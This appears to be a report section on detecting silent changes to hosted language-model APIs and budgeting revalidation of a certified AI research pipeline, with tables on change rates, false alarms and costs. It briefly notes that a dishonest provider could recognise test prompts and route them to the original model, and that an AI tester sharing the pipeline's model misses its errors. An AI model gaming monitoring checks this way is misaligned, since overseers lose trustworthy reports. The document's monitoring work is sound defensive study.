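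Most APIs do not return log probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the first visible token of each answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token. Rounding differences then decide which of them the model returns each time, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model's weights can break the tie, so that the model returns the same token every time. Such a change would not alter the most likely first token for an ordinary prompt.

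The operator finds border inputs by trial and error:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the results with the record.

Chauvin's two teams tested the methods on small open models that they had altered slightly, for example by training them further on a few conversations. The table shows how often a method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give 50%. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

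| Method | Needs | Changed model scores higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, temperature 1 | Text | 67% | $146 |
| Model equality testing, temperature zero | Text | 88% | $67 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |
| Border-input tracking | First visible token | 90% | $2.20 |

The first and third rows come from the log probability study, which used five models. The other two come from the border-input study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between the rows mean little. In addition, the developers of the two cheaper methods ran these comparisons themselves. Still, the costs differ so much that an operator can reasonably choose by price and by what the API returns.

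Newer methods may suit frontier models better. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test has a model make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models favour different answers. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An operator could use the same questions to compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones. But replacing one model with another is a large change, so the result does not show how well the method detects small changes.

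### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) hourly for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes over 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. A hosting company can change how it runs a model even when the weights are open.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
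|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

The absence of changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI is encouraging, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. One of the changes at Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts, which is another reason to record the platform.

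The researchers also designed these alarms to ignore small changes. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's, without using the permutation test, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means, roughly, that the typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely.

The researchers could not confirm most of the changes. When they asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

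The border-input study found a higher rate. It checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, or 3.3 endpoint-years in total, and found that eight had changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With so few changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7, even if the changes were independent.

The difference likely has several causes. Border inputs respond to changes too small to meet the log probability study's threshold. The two studies also monitored different endpoints at different times, and a few related events can distort a short study's results. On 29 January 2026, for example, Together AI redirected one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two of the other changes, at different providers, may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model. However, the 23-day study counted a change only if the results were stable for at least four days before and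 after it. It could therefore detect changes on only about 15 days, so 2.4 may be too low.

Together AI had listed its replacement of the Mistral model in a public changelog, so the 2.4 changes a year include some that an operator could have found there.

Neither study gives a reliable rate for the models that research pipelines mostly use. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, and the first study included no endpoints from Anthropic or Google. The border-input study found suitable prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but most of the endpoints it monitored were cheap. Its method also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because users then can't see the first token.

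### Avoiding false alarms

An unchanged model can easily look changed. Suppose a border input has two tied tokens, A and B, and each is returned half the time. In three new samples, the chance of getting only A is 1/8, and so is the chance of getting only B. In 25% of checks, an unchanged model will therefore return only one of the tokens, which is the same result you would expect if a change had broken the tie.

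Adding prompts makes a false alarm more likely if any one of them can raise the alarm. If each of five prompts has a 25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The operator should therefore require several prompts to produce a single token in the same check.

| Prompts that must produce one token | False alarms per check | False alarms per year, daily checks |
|---|---|---|
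| 1 of 5 | 76% | 278 |
| 3 of 5 | 10% | 38 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Requiring all five nearly eliminates false alarms, but a change that broke only four of the ties would then trigger the alarm one time in four. It is better to require four and repeat the check after an alarm. With daily checks, two false alarms in a row would occur about once in 11 years. The repeat should come at least an hour later, because server load affects which tied token the model returns, so samples taken seconds apart may not be independent.

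Chauvin and colleagues use a similar rule that also considers how often each token appeared in the 50 reference samples. For each prompt, they add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token and divide by two. If tokens A and B each had 50% before and A now has 100%, the result is 0.5. They average the results over the prompts and check whether the average stays above 0.5.

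False alarms accumulate with any method that runs often. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm would raise about 88 a year if it ran every hour. A simple remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm equally among the checks, as with the error budget for revalidation tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use this method, called the Bonferroni correction, in *You've Changed* when they compare many features of a model's text at once. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of daily checks, each check can have only a 0.014% chance of raising one, so it would miss many small changes.

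*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values instead, which accumulate evidence from one check to the next. As long as nothing has changed, the running total has an expected value of at most 1. If the alarm goes off only when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

### What an alarm does not show

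None of these methods shows whether a change matters for research. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training on one conversation, which would probably not affect a study's conclusions. In one alarm at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

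New weights, a different GPU or an extra line in a hidden system prompt can all trigger an alarm, so the alarm alone does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues found that changing an endpoint's configuration could make it fail their test even when the model was the same. The operator should first check that its own settings have not changed.

A model can pass these checks and still have changed. Most of the checks test only the beginning of an answer, so they might miss a provider shortening long answers at busy times. They also run at temperature zero or use only the reported probabilities, while the pipeline may run at a higher temperature, which depends on different code. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model.

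The pipeline's own records can reveal some of the changes that these tests miss. *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation services, uses a hosted model as a judge, and the provider might replace that model. After every run, MOSS saves the judge's identity, its average and median scores, and the share of results that triggered an alert, then compares them with earlier runs. A research pipeline could do the same for its graders and also record the number of tokens, tool errors and retries in each study. Such records might have revealed the memory bug in Claude Code. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation.

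### Responding to an alarm

Because an alarm can mean anything from a harmless server update to a different model, the response should go in stages. For the invented pipeline, it could work as follows:

1. **Alarm.** Hold new findings immediately. Check the pipeline's settings and the provider's changelog and status page, and repeat the test an hour later. If the repeat is clean, release the findings.
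2. **Short reference run.** If the repeat confirms the alarm, the certificate is suspended. Run 20 reference tasks to see whether the pipeline has become much worse.
3. **Full revalidation.** Run all 200 reference tasks and compare the results with the stored results of the certified version, since the provider may no longer offer it.

The 20 tasks for the short run should be ones the pipeline has solved every time in earlier runs, because a failure on such a task is unlikely to be chance. Suppose the unchanged pipeline solves each task 98% of the time, and the operator treats three or more failures as a sign of serious trouble. The unchanged pipeline would fail that often in only 0.7% of runs. If its success rate on these tasks fell by 10 points, the run would detect the drop 44% of the time, about twice as often as the 20-task check for minor changes would.

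The short run is meant to show quickly whether the operator needs to warn people about findings it has already released. A good result does not end the suspension, because the run still misses more than half of such drops and contains no difficult tasks. If the provider reverses the change and the detector matches its old record again, the operator can treat this as a rollback and confirm it with another short run.

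If the full comparison succeeds, the operator has to make a new record for the detector. Border-input tracking also requires a search for new prompts, because prompts that produce ties in one model rarely do so in another. In the field study, this search cost less than one cent per endpoint.

This procedure could lead to many full comparisons. At the rates in the two field studies, a pipeline that uses three hosted models would have between 2.6 and 7.2 changes a year. The yearly error budget for the invented pipeline includes only one emergency comparison. If the models change that often, the certifier needs a larger error budget, stricter tests or a more stable provider.

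### Which findings to hold

A confirmed alarm casts doubt on every study that called the model after the last clean check, including studies that started before that check. If the pipeline produces ten findings a week and each study takes two days, about three studies are in progress when any given check runs.

| Findings to hold | Daily checks | Weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished since the last clean check | 1–2 | 10 |
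| Still in progress | 3 | 3 |
| Total | about 4 | about 13 |
| Total, going back to the clean check before that | about 6 | about 23 |

The last row is for detectors that sometimes miss a change. If each check catches a change 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that the change happened before the last clean check and a 4% chance that it happened before the check before that. It is therefore sensible to go back two checks, though this doesn't help with a change that the detector can never catch.

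Waiting for more certainty makes the list longer. The border-input study counted a change only after it had persisted for four days. If the operator waited that long before holding findings, the pipeline would release about six more. It is better to hold findings at the first alarm and release them if the alarm proves false.

If the changed pipeline passes the full comparison, the operator can release studies that ran entirely on the new version. Studies that were in progress when the change happened should be rerun, because they used an untested mixture of two versions. If the pipeline fails, the operator has to rerun every held study on a certified configuration or have someone check each finding. With weekly checks, that could mean repeating 23 studies instead of six. Daily checks cost so little that there is no good reason to run them less often.

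Intermittent faults are harder to handle because a clean check is only weak evidence that they are absent. Anthropic published its account on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the routing fault began. If the invented pipeline had used Sonnet 4, it would have finished about 60 findings in that time. An operator that saved every model response with its time and platform could narrow the search, for example by looking for studies with stray Thai or Chinese characters. The routing fault left no such obvious trace, so the operator would have to check a random sample of the 60 findings and use the results to decide whether to check the rest.

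### Notice, self-hosting and proof

An operator could negotiate a contract that requires the provider to announce changes, instead of trying to detect them from the outside. This takes little work beyond the negotiation, though a small research group may not have enough influence to get it. Notice would also help with accountability, because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model in the compliance documents may not be the one that users receive after an unannounced update. But a provider can only announce changes it knows about, and Anthropic did not know about its faults for weeks. The contract should therefore also require the provider to report the dates of any fault afterwards and, if possible, list the customer's affected requests.

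Self-hosting avoids unannounced provider changes, but its cost depends mainly on the model's size and how much of the time it is in use. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs would cost about $210,000 for a full year, or $50,000 for 40 hours a week. Staff to run them would cost extra. The operator also has to accept any difference in quality between the best open model and the best hosted one. Renting an open model from a hosting company avoids most of this expense but not the risk of change, as the field studies show.

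The strictest option is inference verification, in which the provider proves which model produced an answer. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a customer check the calculation without seeing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At three minutes each, proofs for a study with 500 model calls would take 25 hours, and frontier models are much larger. Ong and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025) takes far less computation because it uses compact fingerprints of the calculation instead of a full proof, but it still requires the provider's cooperation.

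If the weights are public, the operator can do a similar check without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues' *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model run with the same random seed. The operator could rent GPUs for a few hours a week and check a random 1% of the pipeline's calls. This would probably miss a very rare fault, but unlike the other detectors, it tests the answers the pipeline used.

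## What revalidation costs, and whether it can keep pace with change

Checking a hosted model every day for unannounced changes can cost as little as a few dollars a year. But a confirmed change can lead to a full comparison, which may cost more than months of the research itself. The operator has to pay for task runs, report grading and expert time, and wait for the result.

### What the runs cost

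Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check on a set of 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000. This assumes 100 trials per scenario, or 5,000 runs, at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a frontier model. Runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost only about three cents each because the tasks were short.

Research runs can be much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models each tried to solve 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each attempt was limited to $300 of model usage or 72 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and every other attempt ran out of budget. Running one model on all 68 problems therefore cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. In total, about 190 attempts cost over $220,000, an average of more than $1,100 each.

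The table applies these prices to 198 tasks, the number the invented pipeline needs for a 5-point margin. It also includes the budget Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents for each machine-learning paper.

| Basis | Cost per run | 198 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj, own experiments | $0.03 | $6 |
| Bhardwaj, estimate for complex agents | $5–15 | $990–2,970 |
| Epoch AI, limit per problem | $300 | $59,400 |
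| Kirgis and colleagues, limit per paper | $3,000, plus GPU rental | $594,000 |

Suppose a study by the invented pipeline costs $300. If the old version has to run again too, the comparison takes 396 runs and costs about $119,000. The pipeline's ten studies a week cost $3,000 in total, so the comparison costs about as much as 40 weeks of research.

A spending limit can also change the result. Three of the five problems that Astra eventually solved took more than $300 in every successful attempt, so a test with the usual limit would have counted them as failures. The certificate should state the limit, preferably in tokens. If the limit is in dollars, a price cut lets the model do more work, and the score may rise even though the pipeline hasn't changed.

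### Grading, expert time and new tasks

The next table adds the other costs of a full comparison, assuming experts and staff cost $100 an hour. The experts read both reports on each of the roughly 16 tasks whose outcomes differ, and on 28 other tasks.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 198 runs at $300 | $59,400 |
| Old version | 198 runs at $300 | $59,400 |
| Model grader | 396 reports at $5 | $1,980 |
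| Expert reading | 60 reports, three hours each | $18,000 |
| Planning and analysis | 120 hours | $12,000 |
| Total | | $150,780 |

If the operator can reuse stored results from the old version, the total falls to about $90,000. Grading more open-ended research would cost far more. If a specialist needed three days for each of 198 papers like those in the NeurIPS experiments, grading alone would cost about $475,000.

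The operator also has to keep buying new reference tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all 68 of its Erdős problems were open in August 2026 and that 17 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. A quarter of a test set can therefore lose its value in about two months. If the invented pipeline's certifier replaces 200 tasks a year and each takes an expert one day to prepare, the new tasks cost $160,000 a year.

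The direct test at renewal, in which an independent team repeats 200 of the pipeline's studies, is likely to be the largest expense. If each repeat takes one person a week, the test costs $800,000. With two full comparisons and the new tasks, the certificate costs about $1.26 million a year.

Without a certificate, someone would have to repeat all 520 of the year's findings, at a cost of $2.08 million. Certification saves about 40% of that, but it lets some wrong findings through. Below about six findings a week, checking every finding is cheaper. At 100 a week, checking them all would cost nearly $21 million, while the certificate would cost about the same as before. These figures depend heavily on the assumed prices, but most of a certificate's cost is fixed, so certification makes sense mainly for pipelines that produce many findings.

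### How often models appear and how long they last

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, models stayed at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks. Operators might be tempted to upgrade that often, but they don't have to switch whenever a better model appears.

An operator who stays with one provider faces a similar pace. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply that the company released five Opus models between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. A third-party list at endoflife.date shows seven weeks between OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol.

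Retirements, which force an operator to change models, are much less frequent. The table gives the main providers' retirement terms in the second half of 2026. Its sources are the Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft pages and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Life of a stable model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | At least a year for current models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
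| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No fixed period | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | 18 months, or 12 for some outside developers' models | GPT-4o, August 2024 version: retired on 31 March 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | Unspecified; at least 2 weeks for previews | 12 to 16 months in recent cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released in June 2025, shutdown no earlier than 16 October 2026 |

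The stated notice periods are not fully reliable. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although neither looks like a specialised version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. A certified pipeline should not depend on a preview model. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 16 weeks after its release, and a user in the Google forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* pointed out that the notice was 11 days, short of the promised two weeks. Google moved its "latest" alias to the new model three days before the shutdown, so anyone using the alias had only that long to compare the two.

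A model's retirement date can depend on the platform. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o remains available from OpenAI until January 2027, more than nine months after Microsoft retired it. Microsoft moved many of its customers to GPT-5.1 automatically. Such an upgrade would leave a pipeline running on an untested model. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the pipeline then stops working on the retirement date. A certified pipeline should use that setting, because it is easier to notice that a pipeline has stopped than that it is running on an untested model.

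Providers can also withdraw settings and testing tools. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Even in earlier API versions, its newer models reject any temperature except the default, so an operator whose certificate specifies another value has to change the model and the setting together. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for storing and running customers' tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Operators should therefore keep their own copies of test results and grading rules.

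### Losing a model without notice

Claude Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, requiring the company to block foreign nationals. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

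Access returned on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), and customers of outside cloud platforms waited longer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce, so operators should not assume that the interruption was a one-off.

If the invented pipeline had relied on Fable 5, it would have lost about 27 findings' worth of work. It would also have needed retesting before resuming on 1 July. McCann reports that the models came back with new safeguards and access changes, which could affect how often a model refuses requests or how it uses tools. The operator should treat a restored model as changed until a test shows otherwise.

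The cheapest protection is to keep the previous certified version ready to use. The order covered only Anthropic's newest models, so an older Claude model would have been enough. A quarterly 20-task check that the old version still works with current tools would cost $6,000 each time. A fallback from another provider protects against more kinds of loss, but it needs its own full comparison, at about $150,000.

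### Three weeks of testing and seven weeks between releases

Suppose a new model comes out every seven weeks. An operator who can run 50 studies at once could realistically finish a full comparison in three weeks, because the 396 runs would take eight batches of two days each, and five experts would need another five days to read the reports and decide. If the operator can run only 20 studies at once, the runs alone would take 40 days, and the comparison would end just before the next release. The provider's limits on simultaneous use can therefore matter as much as the price. These limits may be tightest just after a release. In Google's forum thread, a paying customer reported getting only "unavailable" errors from Gemini 3.1 Pro for days.

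An operator who switches to each new model on release day and halts the pipeline during testing has a certified pipeline for four weeks out of seven. Keeping the old version in use until the new one passes avoids the gap. The only drawback is that the model in use is always somewhat out of date. Each model enters service three weeks after its release and is ten weeks old when its successor replaces it.

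Human replication is too slow for this schedule. Repeating 200 studies at one person-week each takes a team of 17 about 12 weeks. By then the next model has been out for five weeks, so an operator who always used the newest model would never have a certificate.

But a model can still do the work it passed a test for after a newer one is released. If the model is available for a year and the replication takes 12 weeks, the operator can use it for up to 40 weeks after that. Revalidation can therefore keep up with retirements even if new models are released too quickly to test each one.

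Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough for a three-week comparison, a repair and a second comparison, but not for a 12-week replication. For Anthropic's models, the operator can plan from the published earliest retirement date. Opus 5.5's is 22 September 2027, so a 12-week replication with its successor should start by the end of June.

Microsoft makes a replacement model available on its general service about 90 days before it retires the old one, but the replacement may reach the regions where a customer has reserved computing capacity only about 30 days before. A three-week comparison on the reserved capacity would leave about nine days to deal with a failure, and Microsoft does not extend retirement dates. The operator should run the comparison on the general service first, then confirm the result with a short test on the reserved capacity.

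### Revalidating less often

Skipping releases is the simplest way to save money. The table assumes that a release comes out every seven weeks, that each comparison takes three weeks and costs $150,000, and that the old version stays in use during the comparison.

| Upgrade to | Comparisons per year | Yearly cost | Age of the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | 7.4 | $1.1 million | 3–10 weeks |
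| Every second release | 3.7 | $560,000 | 3–17 weeks |
| Every fourth release | 1.9 | $280,000 | 3–31 weeks |
| Every sixth release | 1.2 | $190,000 | 3–45 weeks |

IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a consultancy's guide for drug and medical companies, calls full revalidation after every update unaffordable at the current pace. That is true of the invented pipeline, which spends only $156,000 a year on research runs. For a pipeline with 100 times the output, the cost in the first row would be easily affordable.

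Upgrading to every sixth release leaves about seven weeks before the old model is a year old, when Anthropic may retire it. Waiting longer would leave little time to respond to a failed test. A larger jump between models may also require more changes to settings and prompts at once.

Bundling works well for a pipeline that uses several models. If the research model, the literature model and a monitor all need replacing within a few months, one comparison of the complete new pipeline costs $150,000, while three separate comparisons would cost $450,000. The operator has to schedule the comparison around the earliest of the three retirement dates. A new grader still needs its own bridging study.

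Running the old and new versions in parallel on real questions is cheap by comparison. Running the new version on the same 30 studies as the old one for three weeks would cost $9,000. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so this cannot replace the reference tasks. But experts can examine the studies where the two versions' results differ, and they may find problems that the reference tasks did not cover.

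Self-hosting an open-weight model prevents forced retirements and sudden loss of access. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, or about two and a half of the seven-week cycles. That delay adds to any wait between upgrades. At the GPU prices assumed earlier, a year of hosting would cost between a third of and about one and a half times as much as a full comparison. If an open model already meets the 85% standard, self-hosting is probably the best choice for a small pipeline, because the operator can keep the same version for as long as it is useful and spread the cost of a slow human replication over several years.

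Pre-authorised changes reduce the time needed for approval, but they do not reduce the number of runs.

### Letting AI do the revalidation

AI could save relatively little on a full comparison, since people account for only $30,000 of the $150,000 cost. But if agents repeated the 200 studies in the direct test at $300 each, the cost of that test would fall from $800,000 to $60,000, and it would take days instead of 12 weeks.

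The danger is that the tester makes the same mistakes as the pipeline. Suppose the pipeline's true success rate is p and the tester fails to notice a share m of its errors. If the tester never rejects a correct finding, the measured success rate is

p + m(1 − p)

The table shows what happens if a tester built on a different model misses 20% of the errors and one built on the same model misses 70%. Both figures are invented.

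| True success rate | Measured with a different model | Measured with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% |

The same-model tester gives a score of 94% to a pipeline that is clearly below the 85% standard. Comparing the old and new versions does not solve this problem, because the tester measures a drop of only 3 points when the true rate falls by 10.

A certifier can measure how serious this is before relying on an AI tester:

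1. Collect 60 of the pipeline's own reports that experts have already found to be wrong, and mix them with 60 sound ones.
2. Give all 120 to a tester built on the pipeline's model and to one built on another provider's model, without saying which are wrong.
3. Compare how many of the wrong reports each tester approves, and how many sound ones it rejects.

If one tester approves 42 of the 60 wrong reports and the other approves 12, their miss rates are 70% and 20%, each with a standard error of 5 to 6 points. A gap that large would be strong evidence of shared errors. The reports should contain mistakes the pipeline made itself, because planted errors may be easier to recognise. Even then, the set includes only mistakes that someone has caught, and leaving out errors that experts also miss would make both testers look better than they are.

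In principle, the certifier could correct a measured rate for the missed errors. A measured rate of 94% and a miss rate of 70% imply a true rate of (0.94 − 0.70)/0.30, or 80%. But the correction magnifies random error. Even if the certifier knows the miss rate exactly, matching the precision of a perfect tester takes about four times as many tasks here, so using a better tester is usually cheaper.

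Using a different provider's model as the tester does not guarantee that it is independent of the pipeline, because models learn from much of the same text. The certifier therefore has to measure the overlap between them, and the result applies only to the two versions measured. An operator who upgrades both to the same new model on the same day has no valid measurement for either. As with any grader, the tester and the pipeline should change at different times.

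Mathematical proofs can be checked by software that contains no language model and so cannot repeat a model's misreading of a claim. The Epoch AI benchmark uses one such program, Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stated claim and passes the checks of the Lean proof language. People still have to check the formal statements, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed every one that AI had translated into Lean.

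Formalizing a proof can also take an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. Most empirical research has no equivalent of Comparator.

A mixed test may be the best option for now. Suppose agents repeat 200 studies and approve 190, and people then repeat 50 of those 190, chosen at random. This costs $260,000, and the team of 17 finishes its share in about three weeks. If they find three of the 50 wrong, the estimated success rate is 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with about 2 for 200 human replications, so the lower bound falls below 85% and the pipeline does not pass. The mixed test is cheaper, but a pipeline has to exceed the standard by a wider margin to pass it.

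### When an upgrade repays its revalidation

An optional upgrade is worth testing if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the test:

q × N × (g × V + s) > C

Here q is the chance that the new version passes, N is the number of findings it will produce before it is replaced, and g is the expected increase in the success rate. V is the value of getting one more finding right, s is the saving in running costs per finding, and C is the cost of revalidation.

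The last column shows the smallest increase in success rate that the upgrade must deliver to justify a $150,000 revalidation. This assumes that a wrong finding typically leads to a wasted $10,000 follow-up study, the new version has an 80% chance of passing, and running costs stay the same.

| Findings per week | Time in use | Findings produced | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 weeks | 70 | 27 points |
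| 10 | 28 weeks | 280 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 7 weeks | 700 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 28 weeks | 2,800 | 0.7 points |

Upgrading the invented pipeline every seven weeks could never repay the cost, because that would take a gain of 27 percentage points and the pipeline already succeeds 90% of the time. Upgrading every 28 weeks pays off only if the new model removes about two thirds of the remaining errors. A model that cut the cost of a study from $300 to $200 would lower the gain needed over 28 weeks slightly, from 6.7 to 5.7 points.

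The operator has to estimate g before paying for the full comparison. A pilot on 50 development tasks, using stored results from the old version, would cost $15,000 and have a standard error of about 4 points. It could detect an upgrade that makes the pipeline much worse, but it could not reliably distinguish a 6-point gain from no gain. Results from earlier upgrades of the same pipeline are probably a better guide than the provider's benchmark scores. If the estimate is close to the break-even point, the operator can wait for the next release, which will probably offer a larger gain for the same testing cost.

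The formula leaves out new abilities. If a new model can answer questions the old one could not attempt, the operator should also count the value of those findings, provided they fall within the certificate's stated use.

When an upgrade is forced, the operator can't keep the old version and must either revalidate for $150,000 or let the certificate lapse and pay someone $4,000 per finding to repeat the work. Revalidation is cheaper if the pipeline will produce more than about 38 further findings, which takes roughly four weeks. A project due to end within a month of its model's retirement should therefore finish with individual checks.
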